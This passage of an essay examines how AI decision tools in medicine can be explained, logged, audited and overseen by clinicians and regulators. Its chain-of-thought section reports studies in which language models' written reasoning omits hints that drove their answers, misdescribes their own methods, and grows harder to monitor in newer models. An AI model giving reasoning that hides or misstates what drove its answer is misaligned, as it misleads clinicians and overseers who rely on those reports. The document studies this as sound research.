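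The participants were members of the public recruited online, so the results don't show how well one surgeon understands another. They also don't show that humans and algorithms are equally opaque. For recruiters, a gap of 0.8 points remained even after people had tried to explain, and some of that may reflect real understanding. Still, hospital staff's comfort with a human decision is poor evidence that anyone could review it.

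### Is there a double standard?

Some philosophers conclude that critics ask too much of machines. The best-known statement is by Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in three lines:

1. Opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that opaque AI be more transparent.
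3. Therefore, the demand is a mistake.

Evidence that people invent reasons after the fact supports the first premise, and society's willingness to let them make grave decisions anyway supports the second. Zerilli and colleagues also argue that, under a fair standard, algorithms would offer explanations similar to those people give for their own actions and would not need to expose their inner workings. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", in which one explains behaviour by citing beliefs and goals, as people do when they justify their actions.

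Peters points out a gap in the argument for the opening premise. Psychological research shows that people are frequently mistaken about their motives, but it doesn't follow that human decisions are never more transparent than machine ones. Morris and colleagues' results weaken the argument further, since people reported the kind of weights that matter in a trade-off fairly accurately. The premise also treats transparency as one quantity, when software can be much better than people at rerunning a decision and much worse at giving reasons that a reviewer can dispute.

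Peters also argues that giving a reason can shape later decisions. A surgeon who tells a patient "I put pain first" takes on a commitment. Colleagues and patients will expect later decisions to fit it, and the surgeon will often try to make them fit, so the stated reason becomes a better guide to the surgeon's behaviour than it was at first. A program such as LIME describes a network without changing what the network does next, so its descriptions do not become more accurate in this way.

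This seems right about many professionals, and it explains why cross-examining a person can be worthwhile even when memory is unreliable. It is weaker as an account of review, because if the surgeon gave a false reason for the 84-year-old's place, the surgeon can't make it true by behaving better next month. The effect also depends on somebody remembering what the surgeon said. Peters claims only that the effect sometimes makes human decisions more transparent, and leaves open whether human or machine decisions are more transparent overall.

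Another reply, which Peters attributes to Maclure, is that institutions make up for individuals' blind spots. Judges work under rules of evidence and appeal courts, and doctors work among colleagues who can object. But a society could build such institutions around algorithms too, so the argument supports building them and gives little reason to think that machines can never have them.

Hill accepts the first premise but disputes the second. Hill judges hidden processes by whether they are stable, uniform and safe. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes go wrong in familiar ways. AI systems change fast and differ in their data and goals, so theirs may go wrong in ways nobody has seen, such as a new and better-hidden form of racial discrimination. Hill therefore concludes that AI should meet a higher standard.

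Hill's argument is weakest where it assumes that human judgments are uniform. People do agree about an AI that turns the universe into paper clips, which is one of Hill's examples, but the ValuePrism physicians disagreed about medical trade-offs. A frozen version of a model may also be more consistent than a tired doctor. Hill's argument is strongest when a developer keeps replacing the model, because then nobody has time to learn how each version fails.

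Malfunctions are another reason to ask more of machines. We can explain a thing's behaviour by its beliefs and goals while it is working as intended, but if a device fails because of a technical detail, only an explanation of its design will reveal the fault. Engineers and investigators therefore have a strong claim to inspect its inner workings. The case for giving every patient a technical explanation is much weaker. People sometimes need the same kind of inspection, as when a hospital checks whether a surgeon's eyesight is failing.

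Machines also don't have a person's right to mental privacy. This removes one objection to inspecting them closely, but it isn't a reason to do so. A medical system's records still contain a good deal of information about the patients and staff who used it, whose privacy needs protecting.

Zerilli's benchmark, which Peters quotes from later work, is more useful than the general argument because it can be tested. It requires an algorithm's explanations to predict its behaviour at least as well as human decision-makers' explanations predict theirs.

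### Does a model's written reasoning reflect what drove its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like the surgeon's account of the decision, only longer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on the technique from 2024 and 2025. In about 22% of them, the main claims depended on treating the written reasoning as evidence of how a model really worked. The same was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

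The usual way to check a model's written reasoning is to plant a hint. A tester asks a multiple-choice question and the model answers B. The tester asks again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D, the hint almost certainly caused the change, and the tester checks whether the reasoning mentions it. Clinical records contain many similar hints, such as a referral letter that begins "I suspect gout".

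In early tests, models' written reasoning often omitted what had influenced their answers. In a 2023 study that Barez and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed a pattern in the order of the answer options but never mentioned it in their reasoning. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so about 39% of the time.

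*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. When the hint was a user's stated opinion, models acknowledged it 54% of the time, which is worrying for any system that reads referral letters.

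Models often acknowledge what influenced them in reasoning that a doctor may never see. Using a keyword search, Young found such acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that models systematically suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list their influences. In either case, a hospital that stores only the final answer will usually have no record of the acknowledgement.

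These percentages are less reliable than they look. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. More fundamentally, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and can mention it in a closing check that had no influence on the answer. Judging honesty by whether the hint is mentioned will therefore produce errors in both directions.

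The medical studies avoid some of this by altering the reasoning itself. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a small study by Afolabi and colleagues, who deleted one step at a time from models' reasoning on medical questions. Deleting a step changed the answer only about 10% of the time, and improved answers about as often as it harmed them. This probably understates how much the reasoning matters, because if two steps each support a diagnosis, deleting either one will change nothing. Even so, when a doctor reads ten steps and finds them all sensible, nine of them may have made no individual difference to the answer.

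A correct answer from a model doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation of how the model reached it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested models on 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination and found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than incorrect ones. One possible reason is that the models can produce those answers without relying on their written steps. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), misleading hints substantially reduced the accuracy of commercial models on medical questions, and the explanations almost never mentioned the hints. Physicians rated the explanations differently from model to model, while lay people rated them all about equally good. Patients are therefore likely to be poor judges of which explanation to trust.

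Written reasoning still has some value. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as showing that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. Barez and colleagues distinguish reasoning that misleads from reasoning that only leaves things out. When researchers examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59, they found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of carrying digits. A person might make the same mistake in describing their method, but researchers could not have examined the person's thinking in this way to detect it.

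### A fairer comparison with people

The hint tests and the choice-blindness experiments measure different things, so comparing them directly would be unfair. A better comparison comes from *Self-Interpretability* (2025), by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, including Adam Morris from the study of homes and films. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. For each person, they drew random weights for five attributes and showed the model 50 choices that followed from those weights, but never the weights themselves. They then asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute.

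The correlation between the reported weights and the weights the models actually used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller version. Without the training, the models scored close to zero, so common sense can't explain these correlations. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the imaginary people, the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. The nearest equivalent figures for humans, pooled across participants, ranged from 0.52 to 0.74.

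On this narrow task, then, models seem to meet Zerilli's benchmark, at least after training. But the models date from 2024, and they were reporting simple preferences, about things like flats, that researchers had just given them. The results don't show whether a current model could report how it weighs bleeding against clotting, and newer models are not necessarily better at this. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That model can also do far more without writing any reasoning down. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, though still legible.

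Davies and Bearman want developers to publish five measures, including how faithful the reasoning is and how often a monitor misses harmful behaviour. Each of the three leading American developers publishes some, but none publishes all. Davies and Bearman also want qualified outsiders to have access to the full reasoning, because otherwise nobody can check the developers' figures.

If a model states that a patient's age played no part, a hospital's reviewer can change the age and run the case again, several times if the answers vary. If an 84-year-old patient moves up 60 places when her age is changed to 74, the statement was false. Caputo recommends this sort of check for explanations in government decisions. The ability to rerun a case is the machine's greatest advantage in review, because a surgeon can't 'decide the same case afresh with a younger patient. The check works best when the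 facts can be changed independently. Changing the age alone creates a 74-year-old with the medical history of an 84-year-old, and the software may respond to that odd combination. A rerun can also show only that age mattered, not whether it should have.

### What must the hospital record?

The hospital can rerun a decision only if it has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model. Part of the explanation for a decision may also lie outside the model. Perhaps a committee chose the equal weighting in a hurried meeting, or a manager bought software designed for younger patients.

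Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue for reviewing the whole process, from an organisation's commissioning of a system through the choice of training data, the design and testing of the model, and individual decisions, to their effects and any later investigation. At each stage, people would keep records suited to whoever may need to examine them. The approach comes from English administrative law, under which courts have long reviewed officials' decisions as a process, without needing access to the officials' thoughts.

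Cobbe and colleagues think the heavy emphasis on explaining models has drawn attention away from these other stages. Companies sometimes hide their processes to protect trade secrets. Staff may also fail to record something because they don't realize it will matter, which the researchers call "unwitting opacity". The meeting about the weighting, for example, is likely to go unrecorded. Explanations can also shift the work onto the wrong person, since few patients want to study a model before they can complain about it.

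Recording everything can bury the important page in irrelevant material, by accident or on purpose, and detailed logs can turn into surveillance. Cobbe and colleagues want the records to fit the audience. An auditor might need error rates for each district, while the 84-year-old needs to know who decided that benefit should count as much as pain.

For the decisions themselves, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard called MedLog. Every time a model runs, MedLog creates a record with nine fields. For the hip list, the record might look like this:

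| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Header | Time, server and a reference number |
| Model | Version 2.3, with a link to its documentation |
| User | The booking system, on behalf of a named surgeon |
| Target | The patient's hospital number |
| Inputs | Age, pain score, walking distance, X-ray |
| Internal artefacts (optional) | Need 71, benefit 38 |
| Outputs | Place 212 on the list |
| Outcomes | Date of surgery, and a fall while waiting |
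| Feedback | "Should be higher, lives alone" |

Noori and colleagues reviewed such records in four health systems and found faults that earlier tests had missed. In Bern, a model called BEACON warns intensive care staff that a patient's circulation or breathing may soon fail. Among patients who deteriorated within eight hours, its average risk estimate fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last laboratory test got older. The model had partly learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign of low risk, because doctors order fewer tests when they aren't worried. Staff at the bedside would have seen a reassuring fall in the estimate. The developers had looked for this problem before, but their test excluded times when measurements were missing, which is when it occurs.

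A model in New York predicted which patients would miss appointments. It predicted that 32% of evening appointments would be missed, but 59% were. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of nearly three million predictions, so an average would have hidden the error. A certifier can easily overlook this kind of context-dependent failure in advance, but a log can reveal it later.

A reviewer who reruns a question of judgement once and gets a different answer learns little from the change. In the San Diego trial, a language model read patients' records to answer questions for a report on sepsis care, and the hospital asked it each question several times. Its answers agreed 95% of the time overall. They always agreed on whether a patient was pregnant, but two runs differed about 12% of the time on whether the patient had severe sepsis.

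Logs can also expose people's mistakes. In Ho Chi Minh City, staff dismissed or doubted five warnings about one tetanus patient, all issued within six hours of the patient getting worse. Such records help people learn, but staff who expect a reviewer to count every dismissed warning may become afraid to dismiss any.

Linking a recommendation to an outcome in MedLog is often hard because many other things happen to the patient in between. Hospitals may keep the detailed traces for a shorter time than the summaries to save storage and protect privacy, so a complaint could arrive after the traces are deleted. None of MedLog's nine fields is designed to hold the reason for the weighting, so a complete set of records could show that the software gave need and benefit equal weight 2,000 times but not why.

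### Dossiers, model changes and audits

Caputo's proposals for American government agencies would fill some of that gap. Courts currently review an agency's decision using the record of evidence and reasons behind it. An agency that relied on AI would have to add a Model and System Dossier to that record. The dossier would state what the system does, how much say a human has, where its data came from, how well it performs for different groups, how testers tried to break it, and how the agency monitors it. It would also list the available explanations with their known faults, every change to the system, and the officials responsible.

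The dossier would soon be out of date if the agency could replace the model without telling anyone. Under Caputo's "material-model-change trigger", an agency would have to update the dossier, give public notice and explain the likely effects whenever a change significantly altered the results, the factors behind them, the people affected or the basic design. This might matter because the weight given to patients' autonomy rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol while few recommendations changed, and a hospital that watched only its overall results could miss such a shift. Caputo admits that "material" is a standard rather than a rule, so agencies and courts would have to argue about borderline updates.

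Courts would then practise "deference to audit". A judge would check that the agency had tested, documented and monitored the system to a set standard, and that independent auditors had confirmed this. If so, the court would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable, without trying to decide whether the AI had reasoned correctly or taking the agency's word for it because its staff are experts. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not just by saying that AI can't be trusted.

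Caputo argues that machines could eventually be easier to oversee than officials, whose minds are "true black boxes". Researchers can at least examine a network's internal activity, and one good audit can cover millions of decisions. For now, the argument about audits is the more convincing one, since Caputo concedes that current methods give limited insight into large models, but the savings from audits are still a prediction. If the cost of auditing rises as fast as the systems' complexity, the dossier will become another layer of paperwork, and Caputo says the proposal will have failed.

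Presuming that an audited system is reasonable also creates a risk for the person who complains, because she has to find the flaw with fewer resources than the agency has. The dossier gives her lawyer more to examine than a form letter would, but it won't help if she objects to the trade-off itself and the audit found that the software applied it perfectly.

Caputo recognises this limit by separating decisions into three types. Many decisions apply fixed criteria to one person's case, such as whether an applicant meets the legal definition of disability, and AI could make these more consistent and easier to explain. Others, such as setting a limit on air pollution, require technical judgement on complex evidence. The third type is prominent choices between values, such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access. For these, Caputo argues, AI may clarify the options and show who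 would gain and lose, but no technical system can supply the democratic approval that the choice needs. An agency that lets software settle such a question and then presents the result as neutral is "laundering" a value judgement. To guard against this, the agency would have to record how it chose each weight and tolerated error rate.

The hip software belongs to two of these types. Placing one woman on the list looks like applying fixed criteria, and the equal weighting of need and benefit is a value choice that somebody made once and the software now applies to every patient. Not all medical trade-offs call for a public decision. Patients should mainly decide for themselves whether to stay on anticoagulants, and the record should show what they said they wanted and whether it changed the advice. A patient's place on a shared waiting list affects other patients, so the weighting does call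 for a public decision. With good records, the reviewer could establish that the software followed the weighting correctly, and that the woman would have had her operation 11 weeks sooner if need had counted for twice as much as benefit. The panel that approved the weighting, and the public it is meant to represent, should decide whether need ought to have counted for that much.

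## Can a human reviewer supply the judgement that certification leaves open?

Developers answer many of these difficulties by saying that their software only advises. A professional makes the decision, and can adjust the advice for a patient who cares for a disabled husband or is about to leave for Antarctica. A certifier would then only need to confirm that the software is a useful aid. Some courts accept this argument, and American guidance on decision support partly depends on it.

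The professional often has information that the software lacks. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, give the example of the AI Clinician, which recommends doses in sepsis. Electronic records miss some of the fluid that patients lose, so the software might recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged. But they also point out that the software adds little if doctors work out their own view of every case, and that doctors who don't are accepting its advice blindly. Busy doctors will be tempted to accept the advice, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, adds to the temptation. Habli, Lawton and Porter conclude that nobody can assure such software in isolation, because the system now includes the clinician.

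### Catching dangerous advice

In a 2025 simulation, Festor and colleagues tested 38 physicians in a mock intensive care ward with a mannequin, working monitors and an experimenter playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physicians prescribed fluid and vasopressor, saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, meaning extreme overdoses or underdoses.

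The physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. They stopped or asked for a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe ones. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29%, but the 29% leaves out requests for help. The physicians let about 13 unsafe recommendations stand, about six of them without asking for help. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior doctors 28%, and the two groups caught similar shares of the unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors might use some tools only where they can reach a senior colleague.

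Hospitals would not buy software that gave unsafe advice a third of the time, so suppose the true rate were one in 100 and physicians behaved as they did in the simulation. Of every 1,000 recommendations, they would reject about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so counting rejections would be a poor way for a hospital to judge how often the advice was unsafe. Physicians who seldom saw unsafe advice might also stop looking for it.

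A physician who stopped safe advice was not necessarily mistaken, since "safe" meant only that the dose was not extreme. The physician may have had a good reason to prefer another dose, which is the contextual judgement developers rely on, or may have acted out of habit. Without an agreed right dose, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The conditions also favoured the physicians. They were under no time pressure, they knew that nobody had yet tested the supposed AI on current patients, and the bad doses were very bad. The 19 physicians whose gaze the researchers could track looked at the AI's screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, but did not look more at its explanation, the patient's chart or the monitor. They seem to have recognised a bad dose mainly from the dose itself, which would not help them with advice that looks ordinary but makes the wrong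 trade-off for the patient.

Advice can also affect a physician who rejects it. The physicians changed their own prescriptions in 46% of the cases after seeing the recommendation. Festor and colleagues measured its pull as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

A physician who starts at 0.20, sees advice of 0.60 and settles on 0.30 has moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, an influence score of 0.25. These scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, so a physician might refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still move part of the way towards it, though the most strongly influenced physicians tended to ask for a second opinion.

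### Mistakes that look reasonable

An older experiment, *Just Following AI Orders*, tested a less visible fault. Clinicians and members of the public chose whether to send medical or police help to people in a mental health crisis. Their choices were unbiased without advice, but when a biased algorithm told them what to do, both groups sent the police more often to emergencies involving African-American people. Each recommendation could have seemed sensible by itself, because the bias was in the pattern across cases, which a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't observe.

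A larger, more recent experiment is more encouraging. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first compared an AI system's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases, where patients are most likely to need an exception.

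The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions each, with one of three kinds of advice. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. They would have chosen it only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendation. The researchers think the weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider the case.

This is good evidence that physicians can improve on poor advice, though they still missed the optimal treatment in more than 40% of decisions. It does not show that the advice improved their decisions, because 31.8% is the software's score, not that of physicians working alone. The optimal treatment is also only an estimate.

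### Where clinicians want help

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the same research group (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) studied how doctors use advice in their reasoning. They followed six intensive care teams on morning rounds, then had 25 physicians in specialist training think aloud about four complex sepsis cases. In three of the four, the physician could consult software that showed "reasoning cues", single pieces of information such as an unusual feature of the case, the predicted risk under a given plan, or what other doctors had done for similar patients.

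Clinicians resisted help with standard decisions that guidelines already covered, such as giving fluid or vasopressors for low blood pressure. At most, they wanted the software to confirm that they were following the guidelines. They were more interested in help with decisions on which doctors differ, such as how much fluid to give or when to withdraw treatments as a patient recovers. The researchers expect cues to work best where clinicians already see several viable options. This is a limitation because doctors who see no trade-off are unlikely to want help with one, and many participants thought the cases were straightforward even though the researchers had chosen them for their complexity.

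Some participants used the context as developers hope. One suspected that the patient's failing liver was damaging her kidneys, which would mean she needed a higher blood pressure, and so rejected advice to withhold treatment. Others adapted a plan to their own style of practice, much as some of the 24 clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) accepted parts of a recommendation and rejected the rest.

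The cues could also steer people without recommending anything. One patient, Richard, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians whose screens mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid, 12 considered giving them and nine did. Only one of the six physicians without the software considered them. In four cases, physicians turned against their own plans after learning that few others had done the same. "Pretty much nobody did that," one said. This might prevent a mistake, but if the patient is unusual, it might discourage the adjustment that the doctor is there to make. The study did not measure whether the decisions were good, so it can't show which happened more often.

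### The argument for checking before use

The best-known court case on this question concerns COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and five of extended supervision on two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and cited his COMPAS scores. Loomis objected that the formula was secret and that the scores denied him an individualized sentence.

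The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected his appeal. The majority thought a sentence might be unlawful if a COMPAS score decided it, but that judges could weigh the score with other evidence and should feel free to disagree with it. The court required a written warning about the software's possible shortcomings because studies had questioned how COMPAS classified minority defendants. There is a reasonable case for the majority's view, since outside studies had tested the scores' accuracy, the judge had other grounds for the sentence, and a judge without software also works from imperfect information.

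In "Supervising Automated Decisions", a chapter of Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Money, Power, and AI* (2023), Tatiana Cutts argues that human supervision cannot fix a tool that takes the wrong considerations into account, so the tool has to be checked before anyone uses it. Her test for this check depends on what the tool predicts.

Some tools predict things other than a person's conduct, such as whether a treatment will work. For these, Cutts would compare the tool's errors, and how they fall on different groups, with those of people working unaided. If the tool does at least as well, people should use its predictions consistently, without correcting them. If it does worse, they should not use it until someone has fixed it. One of her examples is a score that helps decide who gets a liver transplant. Women on the waiting list had a 19% higher risk of death than men with the same score. A surgeon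 who knows this still has no sound way to work out how far up the list to move a particular woman.

Other tools predict what a person will do. For these, Cutts adds that the prediction should rest only on the person's own past actions, and that the person should have had a fair chance to avoid the consequences. The Opioid Risk Tool fails this test. It estimates whether a patient will misuse painkillers, and its score counts a family history of drug abuse and, for women, sexual abuse in childhood. Its author meant it to identify patients who need closer observation, but some doctors use it to refuse pain relief. A doctor who gives the score even a little weight is still holding that history against the patient. Cutts concludes that such a score should have no weight.

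This argument is strongest where a tool contains a wrong consideration or a wrong weight. Judges who read the warning in the Loomis case learn that a score may be too high, but not by how much. A surgeon who thinks the hip software gives need too little weight can move one patient up, but the weighting stays the same for everyone else.

Cutts's advice not to override a good tool is less convincing in medicine. The sepsis system that was better on average did worse in complex cases, where physicians improved on its advice. A doctor should also override the best available tool if the patient is visibly overloaded with fluid. Cutts does leave room for judgement about what to do with a prediction, so a patient who fears a bleed more than a clot can still refuse a drug that most people would take. A sensible division of labour would have the certifier check the considerations and their weights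 before the tool is used, and the clinician add missing facts and ask what the patient wants.

### Who answers for bad advice?

This division would be unfair to clinicians if they also had to answer for the certifier's part. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warn that this is likely. A liability sink absorbs the blame for a system that someone else designed, as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a Bradford hospital trust, lists "a potential liability sink" among his interests. Suppose software recommends insulin for a man with diabetes, and his doctor doesn't know that the software is less accurate for his ethnic group. NHS England requires a professional to take the final decision and warns that the professional may be legally accountable for it.

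The law in England and Wales, as Lawton and colleagues described it in early 2024, encouraged patients to sue the doctor rather than the developer. To sue the developer under product liability law, a patient had to prove a defect inside opaque software, and the relevant 1987 Act appeared not to cover software sold without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor was cheaper and easier. The doctor's employer would usually pay, but only after a finding that the doctor was at fault. The doctor could ask the developer to contribute, unless the contract ruled this out.

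*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (2023) argues that it matters who is liable even if the patient is compensated either way, because a lawsuit can damage a clinician's career and personal life whoever pays. It adds that developers who expect no liability have no incentive to improve a system beyond what makes it profitable. This lack of incentive should concern certifiers, because they rely on developers to look for faults that the tests missed.

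Lawton and colleagues discuss several remedies. Clinicians and developers could share the risk through a joint insurance scheme, and legislators could extend product liability to software. Designers could also change what the software shows, so that the diabetes system, for example, predicts blood sugar and the risk of a heart attack under each treatment and leaves the doctor and patient to choose. Lawton and colleagues think clinicians could fairly accept liability for a decision they understand and control.

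This design also has the advantage of leaving the trade-off to the patient, but it may not produce better choices. In the experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, physicians given less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment only 42.9% of the time, compared with 56.3% for those who saw a plain recommendation. One result in sepsis, where patients are often too ill to discuss their preferences, doesn't settle the question for diabetes. But developers shouldn't assume that removing the recommendation makes a system safer.

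### Deciding some cases and deferring the rest

Another option is to give people fewer cases to judge. The software would act only where the evidence is strong, and otherwise defer to a person. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) works out such a scheme for kidneys from deceased donors in the United States.

Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recovered from deceased donors in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisations that place kidneys offer each one to patients in order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while hospitals decline the offers. If an organisation expects the kidney to go unused if it follows this order, it can offer the kidney out of sequence to someone further down the list. This may save the kidney, but it passes over patients with higher priority.

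The researchers' models estimate the probability p that someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. Keeping a kidney in sequence when nobody will accept it that early has a cost of 1. Sending a kidney out of sequence when someone would have accepted it has a cost of β. The expected costs are therefore 1 − p for keeping the kidney in sequence and βp for sending it out, and they are equal at

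τ = 1 / (1 + β)

This is again a threshold probability, but the harms are different. Pollack and colleagues set β at 0.5, which makes τ 2/3, so a kidney should stay in sequence if its chance of early acceptance is at least 2/3.

Since p is only an estimate, the scheme uses bounds. Each model places a kidney in a group of similar ones and calculates a 99% confidence interval for the group's rate of early acceptance. If the whole interval lies above 2/3, the model "certifies" keeping the kidney in sequence. If the whole interval lies below 2/3, it certifies sending the kidney out. If the interval contains 2/3, the model abstains. (To certify here is a statistical step that software performs, and no outside body takes part.)

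One of the two models is a decision tree, which applies a series of tests to put each kidney in exactly one group. The other is a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, a large collection of such trees. If a kidney matches several rules, the model uses the lowest and highest of their bounds. If it matches none, the interval runs from 0 to 100% and the model abstains.

An "Arbitrator" then combines the results. It acts if both models certify the same action, or if one certifies an action and the other abstains. It defers if both abstain or if they certify opposite actions. Four of the study's examples show how this works:

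| Kidney | Interval from the tree | Interval from the rules | Arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor quality score, heavy scarring | 3.2–6.7% | 2.3–5.7% | Out of sequence |
| Good score, little scarring | 91.8–93.9% | 88.8–93.2% | In sequence |
| Poor score, little scarring, recovered before 2020 | 49.9–66.3% | 0–100% | Out of sequence, on the tree's evidence alone |
| Good score, more scarring | 48.6–71.0% | 0–100% | Defer |

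Pollack and colleagues tried this on 21,574 kidneys kept out of the models' training. Both models certified the same action for 79.4% of them, and only one model certified an action for another 14.2%. The Arbitrator deferred the remaining 6.5%, or 1,393 kidneys.

When both models certified an action, they agreed 98.0% of the time. This agreement is limited evidence that the action was right, because both models had learned from the same records and could share the same mistakes. Where they agreed, the Arbitrator's choice was consistent with what had happened to the kidney 84.9% of the time. A narrow interval describes a group, so even if 92% of the kidneys in a group are accepted early, the interval doesn't show whether a particular kidney will be among the other 8%.

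The researchers also compared the scheme with XGBoost, a more complex model whose reasoning people can't easily read. XGBoost had an average cost of 0.1307 when applied to every kidney. When the Arbitrator decided only the kidneys that both models certified and left the rest to XGBoost, the average over all kidneys was 3.1% higher. When it also decided those that only one model certified, the average was 9.1% higher. (The paper's appendix gives 3.1% as the extra cost for the kidneys that both models certified, but the figure for those kidneys alone is 4.8%.) Using readable rules therefore adds little to the average cost for kidneys that both models certify, and considerably more for those that only one certifies.

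XGBoost also stood in for the human reviewer, so no person reviewed any of the kidneys. The study therefore shows how many decisions a reviewer would receive, but not how well the reviewer would make them. Those decisions would not be easy, since XGBoost was right about only 70.4% of the deferred kidneys.

### The trade-off inside the cost

All these penalties depend on β. Setting it at 0.5 treats needlessly passing over the patients at the top of the list as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence. If 100 kidneys each have a 60% chance of early acceptance, sending them all out of sequence would be unnecessary for 60 of them, for a penalty of 60 × 0.5 = 30. Keeping them all in sequence would put the other 40 at risk, for a penalty of 40. Sending them out therefore has the lower penalty, although it is the wrong choice for most of the kidneys. Someone who thinks the two errors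 are equally bad would set β at 1. The penalties would then be 60 and 40, and the kidneys should stay in sequence.

The third kidney in the table shows how much β matters when the evidence stays the same. With β at 0.5, the threshold is 66.7% and the tree certifies sending the kidney out. With β at 1, the threshold is 50%, which falls just inside the interval, so the tree abstains. With β at 2, the threshold is 33.3% and the tree certifies keeping the kidney in sequence.

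The measure also counts every bypass equally, however long the patients at the top of the list have waited. It applies the full penalty to any kidney that nobody accepts within 100 offers, although only about 58% of those kidneys were eventually discarded. Pollack and colleagues suggest that studies of clinicians and the staff who place organs could help to set β, but the patients on the list have at least as good a claim to be asked.

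A certifier could treat β with the same caution as p. If reasonable people would accept any value of β from 0.5 to 1, the threshold could lie anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3. The software would act only if a kidney's interval lay entirely above 2/3 or entirely below 1/2, so a person would decide what to do with the third kidney. Pollack and colleagues didn't test this extension. It would send more cases to reviewers, but these would include those where the disagreement about values changes the answer.

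### What deferral misses

Software that defers when it is uncertain can still be wrong when its uncertainty is low. One of the tree's rules sends certain kidneys out of sequence that have good quality scores but high creatinine, which can be a sign of recent injury. The interval is 15.8% to 53.4%, well below the threshold, because hospitals have usually been slow to accept such kidneys. But recent studies suggest that injured kidneys do not necessarily fail sooner after a transplant. The rule predicts hospitals' past behaviour well, but hospitals may have been wrong to hesitate over these kidneys.

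Pollack and colleagues therefore added the kind of check before use that Cutts recommends. They had an AI agent based on GPT-6 compare the scheme's 113 rules with published research. It proposed keeping 62, referring 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. A panel of doctors could realistically read 113 rules, but not review 21,574 kidneys. The trial was exploratory, since the agent chose its own literature and criteria and doctors have not yet validated its conclusions. Reversing a rule could also backfire. If hospitals go on refusing injured kidneys, keeping one in sequence will waste it, however good the research is.

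A system also can't defer a case because of a fact that nobody recorded. Anticoagulant software would treat the patient bound for Antarctica like thousands of others and give her a confident recommendation. A deferral scheme would need a way for patients or their doctors to send a case to a reviewer, and the reviewer would need time to consider it. The physicians in the intensive care simulation could take as long as they liked, but someone deciding where to send a kidney can't, because the kidney deteriorates in the meantime.

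## What do regulators approve before use, and what do they leave for later?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also considers how much time a doctor has to act. A program may not need approval if the doctor can check the basis of its advice before acting on it, but the FDA treats it as a medical device if the doctor has to act within minutes. British and European regulators use different criteria, but all three systems rely on checks before use, the professional who uses the software, and monitoring afterwards.

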